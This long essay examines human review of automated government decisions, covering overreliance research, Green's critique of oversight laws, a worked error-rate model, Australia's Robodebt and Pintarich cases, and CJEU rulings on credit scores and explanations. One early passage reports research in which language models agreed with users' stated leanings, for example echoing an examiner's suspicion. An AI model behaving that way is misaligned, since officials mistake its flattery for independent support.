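Experiments in which tax auditors or bank examiners take advice from language models are rare, so most evidence comes from other kinds of work. In one study of a task close to supervision, researchers at the Federal Reserve Board and the US Treasury tested AI-assisted methods for extracting information from banks' financial disclosures, and estimated that the methods could save up to 268 hours on the full task. Accuracy and speed depended partly on how skilled people were with AI tools and how well they knew the subject.

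Hiring experiments give much more worrying results. Norton (2026) reports that recruiters followed biased advice 90% of the time (*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*). This may be consistent with the JRC's 55%, because people can easily follow a recommendation when the candidates look equally good and nothing in the files counts against it. An official who must choose between two equally suspicious tax returns is in a similar position.

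Language models also adapt their answers to the person asking. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants did tasks such as allocating a portfolio and forecasting the stock market. They stated which way they were leaning, consulted a language model and then made a final decision. The model's replies tended to agree with the participant in all 30 tasks. A bank examiner who types "I think this lender is under-reserved, do you agree?" may therefore get a reply that only restates the suspicion in better writing. If the examiner then records that the AI reached the same conclusion, a committee could mistake this for independent support.

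*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that long written answers also make overreliance harder to measure. A tax inspector either accepts a risk flag or rejects it, but an economist may accept most of a ten-paragraph memo and miss one false figure. Researchers can also study how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model that the researchers had supplied with plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped trying to understand the task. Some hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) notes that such habits show up in interaction logs but not in the finished work.

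### Deciding first, explanations and accountability

One remedy for overreliance is to make people think before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with designs that, for instance, asked participants to decide first or made them wait for the recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did, but participants liked them less, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. An institution that adopts such a design should expect staff to complain, and perhaps to enter a careless first answer to get to the recommendation.

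An official who forms a view before consulting a language model should write it down but keep it out of the prompt, because the model may otherwise agree with it. Having committed to a view, the official may still ignore good advice.

Explanations of AI advice have had mixed results. They made no difference to the Dutch police officers' trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations helped if they made the answer easier to check. This matters for the design of supervisory tools. If a tool labels a bank "Weak governance: high risk", a link to the page of the board minutes where directors skipped a vote would let the supervisor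 check the label instead of taking it on trust.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which telling people how unsure a model was helped them recognise unreliable advice and reduced overreliance. This can only help to the extent that the stated uncertainty is accurate. For example, a model that sounded confident about a table it had misread would make the reviewer's job harder.

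Accountability can also make reviewers more careful, depending on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants using an automated aid made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A manager who asks inspectors to account only for the number of files they close should not expect the same benefit. Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong, which the JRC's participants rarely did in their jobs. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

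### Green's case against human oversight rules

Many laws allow governments to use algorithms provided a person oversees the decision. Green challenged this approach in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), after collecting 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some documents restrict decisions based solely on automated processing, while others emphasize officials' discretion or require meaningful human input. Lawmakers rarely cited evidence that people could provide the oversight these rules required.

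Green starts from that evidence, most of which suggested that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms as the policies require. If so, an oversight rule gives little protection, but it still makes the algorithm look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. The rule also makes it lawful to use a tool that would be too inaccurate or unfair to use alone. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to the person overseeing it, who becomes what Elish called a "moral crumple zone."

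Green proposes a two-step process for government use of algorithms, rather than banning them all or letting them decide alone. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. It would then have to publish this justification and win public approval before using the tool. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would be unacceptable even with a human reviewer.

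The best replies to Green come from studies of child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose screening tool was among those covered by the 41 documents. Call screeners there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that workers also reduced the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced.

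These screeners had their own information about each case, so they could notice when a score did not fit. We can therefore infer little from them about what a reviewer can do with only the score. Senegal's inspectors are also hard to reconcile with a sweeping version of Green's claim, since their judgment was more useful than the risk score. However, the property census is a problem for Green's critics because it shows that human involvement can make a sound method worse.

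One practical problem with Green's proposal is that an agency cannot show how well reviewers work with a tool before anyone has used it. The agency could address this with a trial on old cases whose outcomes are known. Full publication could also help tax evaders avoid detection by a risk model, although an agency could show the details to auditors in confidence. I think Green overstates how consistently reviewers fail but is right that the agency should have to prove that its reviewers help.

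### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps can be worked out from three rates. The following illustration is original and its figures are invented. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The error rate after review is then:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

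The first term covers AI errors that the reviewer misses, and the second covers new errors that the reviewer introduces. Suppose an AI tool assesses 10,000 tax returns and gets 5% of them wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct assessments. That leaves 300 of the original 500 errors and adds 285 new ones, so the review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

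Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. This requires *ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. If the AI's error rate is 5%, *d* must be more than 19 times *f*, so a reviewer who wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs would need to catch more than 57% of the errors.

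The same reviewer can be useful with a poor model and harmful with a good one:

| AI error rate | Errors per 10,000 before review | Errors per 10,000 after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 357 |
| 5% | 500 | 585 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 870 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,440 |

This reviewer breaks even at an AI error rate of about 7%. An institution that improves its model should therefore retest its review process, even if the reviewers have not changed. Their catch rate may also fall as they lose practice, a concern the European Central Bank has raised about its own supervisors.

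Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, which they seldom are. If each AI error would wrongly stop a family's benefit and each wrongful override would only delay a payment by a day, the review could be well worth having even with 585 errors. An institution can account for this by weighting each kind of error by its estimated harm, and it should also include the cost of the reviewers' time. A person's right to have a human consider their case may justify review even if this calculation does not.

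Managers often track how often reviewers override the AI, but the override rate alone is a poor measure of how well they review. The reviewer in the example overrides 4.85% of outputs. Another reviewer could override the same share while catching 80% of the errors and wrongly changing only about 0.9% of the correct outputs, which would leave a final error rate of about 1.85%. About 82% of the second reviewer's overrides would be right, compared with 41% of the first's. Review reduces the number of errors only when more than half of all overrides are right.

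An institution can check this by giving a random sample of overridden cases to independent experts who do not know what the AI or the reviewer decided. To learn how many errors remain, it also needs a random sample of the outputs reviewers accepted. It must store the AI's original output before anyone edits it. It cannot treat the reviewer's decision as the correct answer, because officials make mistakes, and the Dutch benefits model learned from them.

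A small sample may contain too few errors to show how often reviewers catch them. With a 5% error rate, 200 cases would contain only about ten errors. Planting 100 realistic errors in test files would give a much better estimate, accurate to within roughly ten percentage points. The test files should also include correct outputs, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them, and staff must remove the files before they can affect a real person. Reviewers who know they are being tested may be unusually careful, so the results probably need checking against ordinary cases.

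Averages can also hide selective adherence. Suppose the reviewer in the example catches 60% of errors that harm one group of taxpayers but only 20% of those that harm another group of the same size. The average is still 40%. If the other rates are unchanged, review lowers the first group's error rate from 5% to 4.85% and raises the second group's to 6.85%. The institution would see this only if it measured the rates for each group separately.

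## Australia's automated debts and the tax letter that was not a decision

Reviewers can catch errors only in the cases they review. In two Australian cases, the law assumed that an official had made a judgement, but no official had. From 2015 to 2019, the government's Robodebt scheme used averaged incomes to claim debts from people who had received welfare payments. In 2018, a court ruled against a taxpayer who had relied on a letter from the tax office, because nobody there had made the decision that the letter appeared to contain.

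Neither case involved machine learning. The Robodebt software compared income records and did some division, and the tax letter came from a template. But a Senate committee pointed out in the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* that simple automation and AI raise many of the same concerns about error, transparency and accountability. Responsibility is also easier to judge when the technology is simple, because nobody can blame an opaque model for what went wrong.

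### How averaging created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office recorded the total an employer had paid someone over a year or a period of employment. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared these totals with what recipients had declared. When a difference was left unexplained, the department calculated some debts from averaged tax office data, according to Services Australia, as the department is now called. The software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

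Suppose a hotel keeps a casual worker on its books for the whole tax year, which runs from July to June, but gives her shifts only from January. Until then she has no work and claims a benefit. She then earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000. The figures are invented and the rules simplified. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of wages above $100.

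| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $0 |
| Wages after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged wages | $50 | Not claimed |
| Apparent overpayment | $450 | $0 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging leaves her annual income unchanged but moves half of it into months when she earned nothing.

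If the hotel had reported that she worked only from January to June, the software would have spread her wages over those months and found no debt. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that the averaging period was often whatever period the employer had indicated (quoted on the law blog barnoldlaw, 2023). A person's debt could therefore depend on how an employer had filled in a form.

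Averaging sometimes gives the right answer. Under the same rules, a person whose wages alternate between $400 and $800 is entitled to the same total benefit as someone who earns a steady $600. The error appears when wages move in and out of the range where the benefit tapers, as they do when someone finds or loses a job. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission explained in The Conversation that averaging effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That assumption was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. Students were at particular risk because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

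### From checking by staff to proof by recipients

Under the scheme, staff also investigated less before claiming a debt. If the records differed, the recipient had to go online and explain why, according to a Royal Commission passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia. The software averaged the employer's figure if the person did not reply, did not give enough detail, or agreed with the tax office's figure. The hotel worker could truthfully confirm that she had earned $26,000 that year and still receive a false debt, because the dispute was about when she earned it.

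The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need payslips from five years earlier. In Senate committee evidence reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022), one casual worker said they never knew in advance how much their next pay would be. The agency had told them to guess, then claimed a large debt. The worker showed the agency some payslips, but that "didn't change a thing".

Dutch officials could also cut a benefit when a parent did not reply, but Robodebt raised a debt when a recipient did not reply, without needing an official to interpret the silence. In practice, recipients had to show that they did not owe the debt, even though the burden of proof was on the department.

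An official asked to approve each debt could have checked that the division was correct, but could not have confirmed the income without the fortnightly payslips and the time to get them.

A better model would not have solved the legal problem either. Software trained on work patterns might have correctly estimated that the hotel worker earned nothing before January, but an estimate of her wages would still not have been evidence of them. The department could reasonably have used either method to choose whom to ask about their income, as long as it established their actual earnings before demanding money.

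In late 2019, Deanna Amato's challenge to her debt reached the Federal Court. Justice Davies ordered that averaged fortnightly income alone was not enough to establish a debt. The judge made the order by consent, meaning that the government had agreed to it, although news reports usually describe it as the court ruling the scheme unlawful. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the government had already announced on 19 November that it would stop using averaged income to raise debts without other proof.

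### Who knew, and when

The government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, who delivered the final report in July 2023. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She also found it remarkable how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal.

Lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, a legal publication. But in January 2015, staff at Human Services told their minister, Marise Payne, in a brief that the law might need to change.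 Officials at Social Services raised the same concern with Human Services throughout January and February. The scheme still went ahead as a budget measure that year.

The government had further chances to stop the scheme. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's prudential supervisor. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected averaging in many individual cases. Each ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the department kept using the method on everyone else. The right of appeal did little for people who paid because they assumed the government's figures were right.

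Estimates of the money involved differ partly because some count the debts raised and others count the money collected. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and that there was a $1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

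A later class action settlement provides another $475 million for about 125,000 people. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government said in September 2026 it would exempt these payments from tax and income tests, and that victims were due to receive them before the end of the year. Katherine Prygodicz, who launched the class action, had twice faced demands for a debt of more than $14,000.

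### What happened to the officials

A sealed section of the Royal Commission's report referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate them, saying that it was unlikely to obtain significant new evidence (The New Daily, *Anti-corruption watchdog won't pursue robodebt referrals*, 2024). But in April 2025 it opened an investigation, which included interviews and private hearings with more than 40 witnesses.

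The NACC published its findings in March 2026. It concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee. He knew of the 2014 advice, according to Information Age.
- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation of the scheme in 2017.

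The NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise their advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions made during the investigation, though the inquiry could.

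Both findings concern officials who misled someone entitled to an honest answer. Neither official was found corrupt for choosing an unreliable formula or letting it replace evidence. This is reasonable for a body that investigates corruption, since a bad method is not necessarily corrupt. But it means an anti-corruption inquiry cannot be the main way to hold people accountable for a harmful system. The Ombudsman asked about Robodebt while it was running, and an honest reply in 2017 might have ended it two years sooner.

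### A letter that nobody read

According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Joseph Pintarich had filed four tax returns late and owed about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive the interest.

An officer in Hobart discussed the debt with Pintarich by phone. The officer wrote in a note that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered waiving the interest. Pintarich remembered the officer promising that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

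The officer typed some details into a bulk letter template, and the system generated and sent a letter under a deputy commissioner's name. The officer did not read it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was about $17,000 more than the tax alone, but nearly $318,000 less than the total debt. Pintarich's bank lent him the money on the basis of the letter, and he paid on time.

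In February the officer told the accountant that the office was still reviewing the interest. In May it refused to waive most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90. It later acknowledged it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already waived nearly all the interest in the letter and could not decide again.

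### Why the letter was not a decision

Like Pintarich, all three appeal judges read the letter as an offer to accept the lump sum in full payment of his tax and interest, but he lost by two votes to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive the interest needed a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it. The letter could be the outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the waiver. He did not think he had the power to grant it, because an internal policy limited officers at his level to waiving up to $75,000, although his legal power had no such limit.

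The majority took their test from an earlier refugee case, which Australian Public Law's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) identifies as the source of the two elements. In that case, nobody disputed that a tribunal member had reached a conclusion, and the question was when it became final. The majority acknowledged the difference but saw no reason not to apply the same description to a tax waiver.

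Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a court should ask whether the officer was doing his normal work and whether outsiders would understand the result as a decision. The officer had authority over the request, had discussed it with Pintarich and had deliberately created the letter. Kerr compared him with an official who dictates a letter, receives a faulty typed version and signs it without checking, and who could not later deny having made a decision.

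Kerr also warned that automated systems were already making bulk decisions for several government departments, with people involved only on review. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". The majority expected such mismatches to be rare, but Kerr doubted this because human and automated decisions were becoming so closely linked.

In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success. A practitioner writing for The Tax Institute (2018) complained that debating whether a decision existed did not help in any practical way to run a modern tax system.

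### When not reading protects the authority

The majority's rule gives an authority a way to disown its software's mistakes. Suppose an officer means only to give a taxpayer more time to pay, but an AI tool drafts a letter that waives the taxpayer's penalty. If the officer reads the letter, agrees with it and sends it, the waiver probably binds the authority. But if the officer sends it unread, the authority can argue that nobody decided to waive anything, which leaves it in a stronger position than if the officer had been careful.

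The taxpayer is also badly placed to contest the argument. Pintarich could see the letter but not what the officer had been thinking, and the best evidence of that came from the officer's own notes and testimony. An institution that keeps good decision records might use them against a person who had no reason to think they differed from the letter.

A serious argument supports the majority's approach. Parliament allowed the tax office to waive this kind of interest only if it was satisfied that certain conditions applied, and nobody had considered whether they did. If every letter counted as a decision, a faulty template could waive thousands of debts. Before he paid, Pintarich had also received statements showing that interest was still accumulating, which might have made him doubt the letter.

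Kerr answered that the law already had ways to deal with mistaken decisions. In some circumstances, an authority may treat a seriously flawed decision as invalid and decide again. The tax office chose not to argue this. If it had, it would have needed to defend setting aside its own mistake, instead of maintaining that it had decided nothing.

The ruling left two arguments undecided. Pintarich tried to argue on appeal that the letter had created a contract, or that the tax office should be bound by the letter because he had relied on it. The majority refused to consider these arguments because he had not raised them at trial, when the office could have responded with other evidence. Another taxpayer who raised them at trial might do better.

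The same rule could also make it harder for an authority to enforce an automated decision. If a computer imposes a penalty that no person considers, the recipient can argue that there was no decision. But winning that argument could also work against the recipient, because a tribunal may then have no decision to review. The EU Court of Justice has taken a broader view of what counts as a decision under data protection law.

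Legislators can avoid the problem by giving computer outputs the legal force of official decisions. Australia's business names law already did this when the court decided *Pintarich*. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, now advises that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. Such authority can make the output legally valid, but it doesn't replace the reasoning an official would have done, so the institution still needs someone who can explain the result and correct it.

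### Reform by late 2026

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government agreed in 2023 to consider one (Brookes, *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*). The Attorney-General's Department issued a consultation paper in November 2024 and took responses until January 2025. In August 2025 it was still considering a framework, according to its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of leading the framework's development (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

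Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. With some exceptions, it would stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, and it would require them to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) on OPAX, a site that tracks parliamentary business. High-risk decisions would need human oversight and a way to override the system. OPAX recorded no progress after the day of introduction.

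Chaney also wants a right to fast review. That would help people like the hotel worker, but only if review bodies could handle the cases. Boughey (2026) observes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

A bill to reform Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, proposed letting computers exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements and make decisions that require someone to form a state of mind, according to a summary of Barlow, in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making*. Software could then meet a legal requirement written for a person, which would address the gap that *Pintarich* exposed. Weisenberger (2026) reports in *Robodebt encore?* that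 the bill passed in August 2026 amid official denials about automation.

A narrower change to privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including government agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies if they use software to make decisions that seriously affect individuals, or to do much of the work that leads to those decisions. They must also describe the kinds of decision and personal information involved, as Mondaq explains. These privacy policies could reveal that an agency matches tax records with benefit claims. But the hotel worker would not necessarily learn from them that the agency had averaged her wages, which she would need to know to contest the debt.

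Auditors have also examined the tax office's use of AI. In November 2026, the office again faced comparisons with Robodebt, this time over "nudge" letters about unpaid contributions to employees' retirement savings. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, said the office had paused the letters while it improved its processes, according to *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026). The office had good reason to pursue employers, having reported that more than $7 billion of the $120 billion owed to employees' retirement accounts each year went unpaid. A letter that only prompts an employer to check its records may not be a decision, but an employer who trusts the figure may pay an amount that no one at the tax office has checked.

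## The EU Court of Justice on scores, decisions and explanations

Joseph Pintarich lost his case in Australia because no official had made up their mind about his interest. Under EU data protection law, a decision does not always require that mental step. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, held that a credit score can itself be a decision, even though a computer produced it and a bank, rather than the scoring company, refused the loan. In 2025 it ruled on what a company must tell a person it has scored. Both cases involved private companies, but tax authorities and benefit agencies in the EU must follow the same regulation.

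### What Article 22 prohibits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if these have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An automated decision to cancel a benefit has a legal effect. An automated refusal of an online credit application, an example from the regulation's preamble, may significantly affect the applicant even if it does not change their legal rights.

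Although the article describes a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it and provides safeguards. Taxation isn't based on a contract, so a tax authority will usually need legislation. The preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which the law may allow automated decisions.

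Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The organisation must also tell people that it automates decisions and what the consequences may be, and give them what the regulation calls "meaningful information about the logic involved". It must provide this information when it collects the data and again if the person asks.

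These duties to inform apply to automated decisions, so an organisation that can say it only calculated a score and somebody else made the decision has a good chance of avoiding them.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells information about whether people are likely to pay their debts. It compares a person with others who have similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as those others did. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the company. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of the data, which she said were wrong.

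SCHUFA gave OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

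The CJEU held that the word "decision" was broad enough to cover a calculated probability, such as the credit score SCHUFA had produced automatically. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant. Producing it was therefore an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

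The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could tell OQ that it had decided nothing and owed her no explanation. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. This is a small version of the problem of many hands, and the Court dealt with it by placing the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated.

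SCHUFA now needed one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought only a German law on credit scoring could provide one, but doubted that it did, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide. Lawmakers elsewhere could easily make the same mistake by writing that inspectors "may use risk scores" without authorising anyone to produce them.

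A weakness of the ruling is that it depends heavily on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about banks. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website for legal commentary, points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The CJEU did not say how often a recipient must follow a score to be "drawing strongly" on it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that rejects everyone below a cut-off, but only information at a bank whose staff read it alongside payslips and a business plan. A company that produces scores therefore needs to find out how its customers use them.

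### When officials nearly always follow the score

Suppose a benefits agency's software flags 500 claims as probably ineligible. Officials look at each one and refuse 485, or 97%. The agency says its officials make every decision. After SCHUFA, this is no longer a complete answer, because 97% looks very much like the "almost all cases" described in that judgment.

Officials may agree with the software often because its flags are right, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that they deferred to it. A court would learn more from what officials do when a flag is wrong, which the agency can test by planting errors. The agency should do this before anyone sues, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they process data lawfully. The Dutch tax authority has tried to prove that its human review is meaningful.

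The agency can also argue that it both produces the flags and makes the decisions, so a claimant knows whom to ask and the agency has the information it needs to answer. The CJEU was worried about a gap between organisations and referred to the "three stakeholders" in the case. However, it also relied on the broad meaning of "decision" and on the determining role of the score, and neither depends on how many organisations take part. Neither the 2023 ruling nor the 2025 one settles the point. The agency's position would be much weaker if it received the flags from the tax authority, because that arrangement would closely resemble the one between SCHUFA and the banks.

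A score can also affect someone without leading to a refusal. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials left the benefit uncut in "almost all" of the applications the model selected, but new applicants received no money until the review ended. A parent could argue that the selection itself significantly affected her before any official had opened the file. That seems a better argument than one based on how often officials agreed with the model.

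If producing the score is an automated decision, adding a signature to the letter will not make the decision lawful. The agency needs a law that permits the scoring. According to the CJEU, that law must require the agency to use suitable statistical methods, correct inaccurate data, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discrimination. It must also allow the claimant to reach a human reviewer and challenge the result.

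### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind its assessment of CK. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score.

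After losing, Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no more information. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had already met its obligations, so CK had to sue again. The Vienna administrative court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she first won.

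An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check that this information was true, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and easily understood form. The explanation had to let her tell which of her data the company had used. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not meet this standard. The owner of a system must explain it even if it is complicated.

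The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively exercise their right to contest an automated decision unless they know why it went against them. A vague summary is therefore not an adequate explanation, because it gives them nothing specific to dispute. A formula can also be inadequate, because they may be unable to find the fact they need in it.

The words "actually applied" may be the most demanding part of the ruling. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result that led to the refusal, including why that result differed from the one it had shown CK. An agency could unintentionally break the same rule if it asked a language model to write a refusal letter from a claimant's file and final score, because the letter might give sensible reasons that had no effect on the score. To check the letter, the agency needs a decision record with the original data and the version of the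 model that produced the score.

### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal data about other people.

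Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because the regulation requires a case-by-case assessment, and a government cannot decide the outcome in advance.

A public agency that buys a risk model should therefore make sure its contract lets it hand over the vendor's material. Otherwise it may have to choose between breaking the contract and defying the court. The procedure is less helpful to the person concerned. CK would first have to bring a complaint, which few people will do over €10 a month, and then trust the authority or court to examine any evidence she was not allowed to see.

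### Three letters to one applicant

Suppose a public lender's computer system automatically rejects a baker's application for a loan to buy a new oven because she scored 52 points and needed 60.

| Factor | What the system recorded | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,100 | 22 of 30 |
| Existing debts | €6,000 | 10 of 25 |
| Late payments in the past year | Two | 5 of 25 |
| Time in business | Four years | 15 of 20 |
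| Total | | 52 of 100 |

The lender could write, "We assessed your personal and financial data and found that your creditworthiness was insufficient." This is as uninformative as what Dun & Bradstreet told CK, so the baker can reply that she disagrees but does not know what specifically to dispute.

It could instead send her a formula:

*S* = 0.30*I* + 0.25*D* + 0.25*L* + 0.20*T*

*S* is the total score, and *I*, *D*, *L* and *T* are her results for income, debts, late payments and time in business, each from 0 to 100. The formula is correct and much simpler than most real ones. But she cannot learn from it what the lender recorded about her or how two late payments led to a result of 20 out of 100.

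A third letter would probably be adequate:

> Our computer system refused your application because you scored 52 points and needed 60. It used four facts about you: your income of €2,100 a month (22 points out of 30), your debts of €6,000 (10 out of 25), two late payments in the past year (5 out of 25) and your four years in business (15 out of 20). With one late payment instead of two, you would have scored 62 and we would have approved the loan. You can contact us if any of these facts is wrong or if you want a member of staff to reconsider the decision.

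The baker sees at once that one of the payments recorded as late was a phone bill she paid on time. She sends her bank statement, and a staff member corrects the record. Her score rises to 62, which is enough for the loan.

The sentence about having one late payment follows the CJEU's suggestion that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. This works even for a model that nobody can easily describe, because staff can change one fact and run the model again. But the lender chooses which fact to change. It could truthfully tell the baker only that an income of €3,000 would have earned her the missing eight points and the loan. She would then not learn about the phone bill. The letter should therefore also list the data and show how each item counted. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025* likewise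 interprets the ruling as covering both which data a company used and how it used them.

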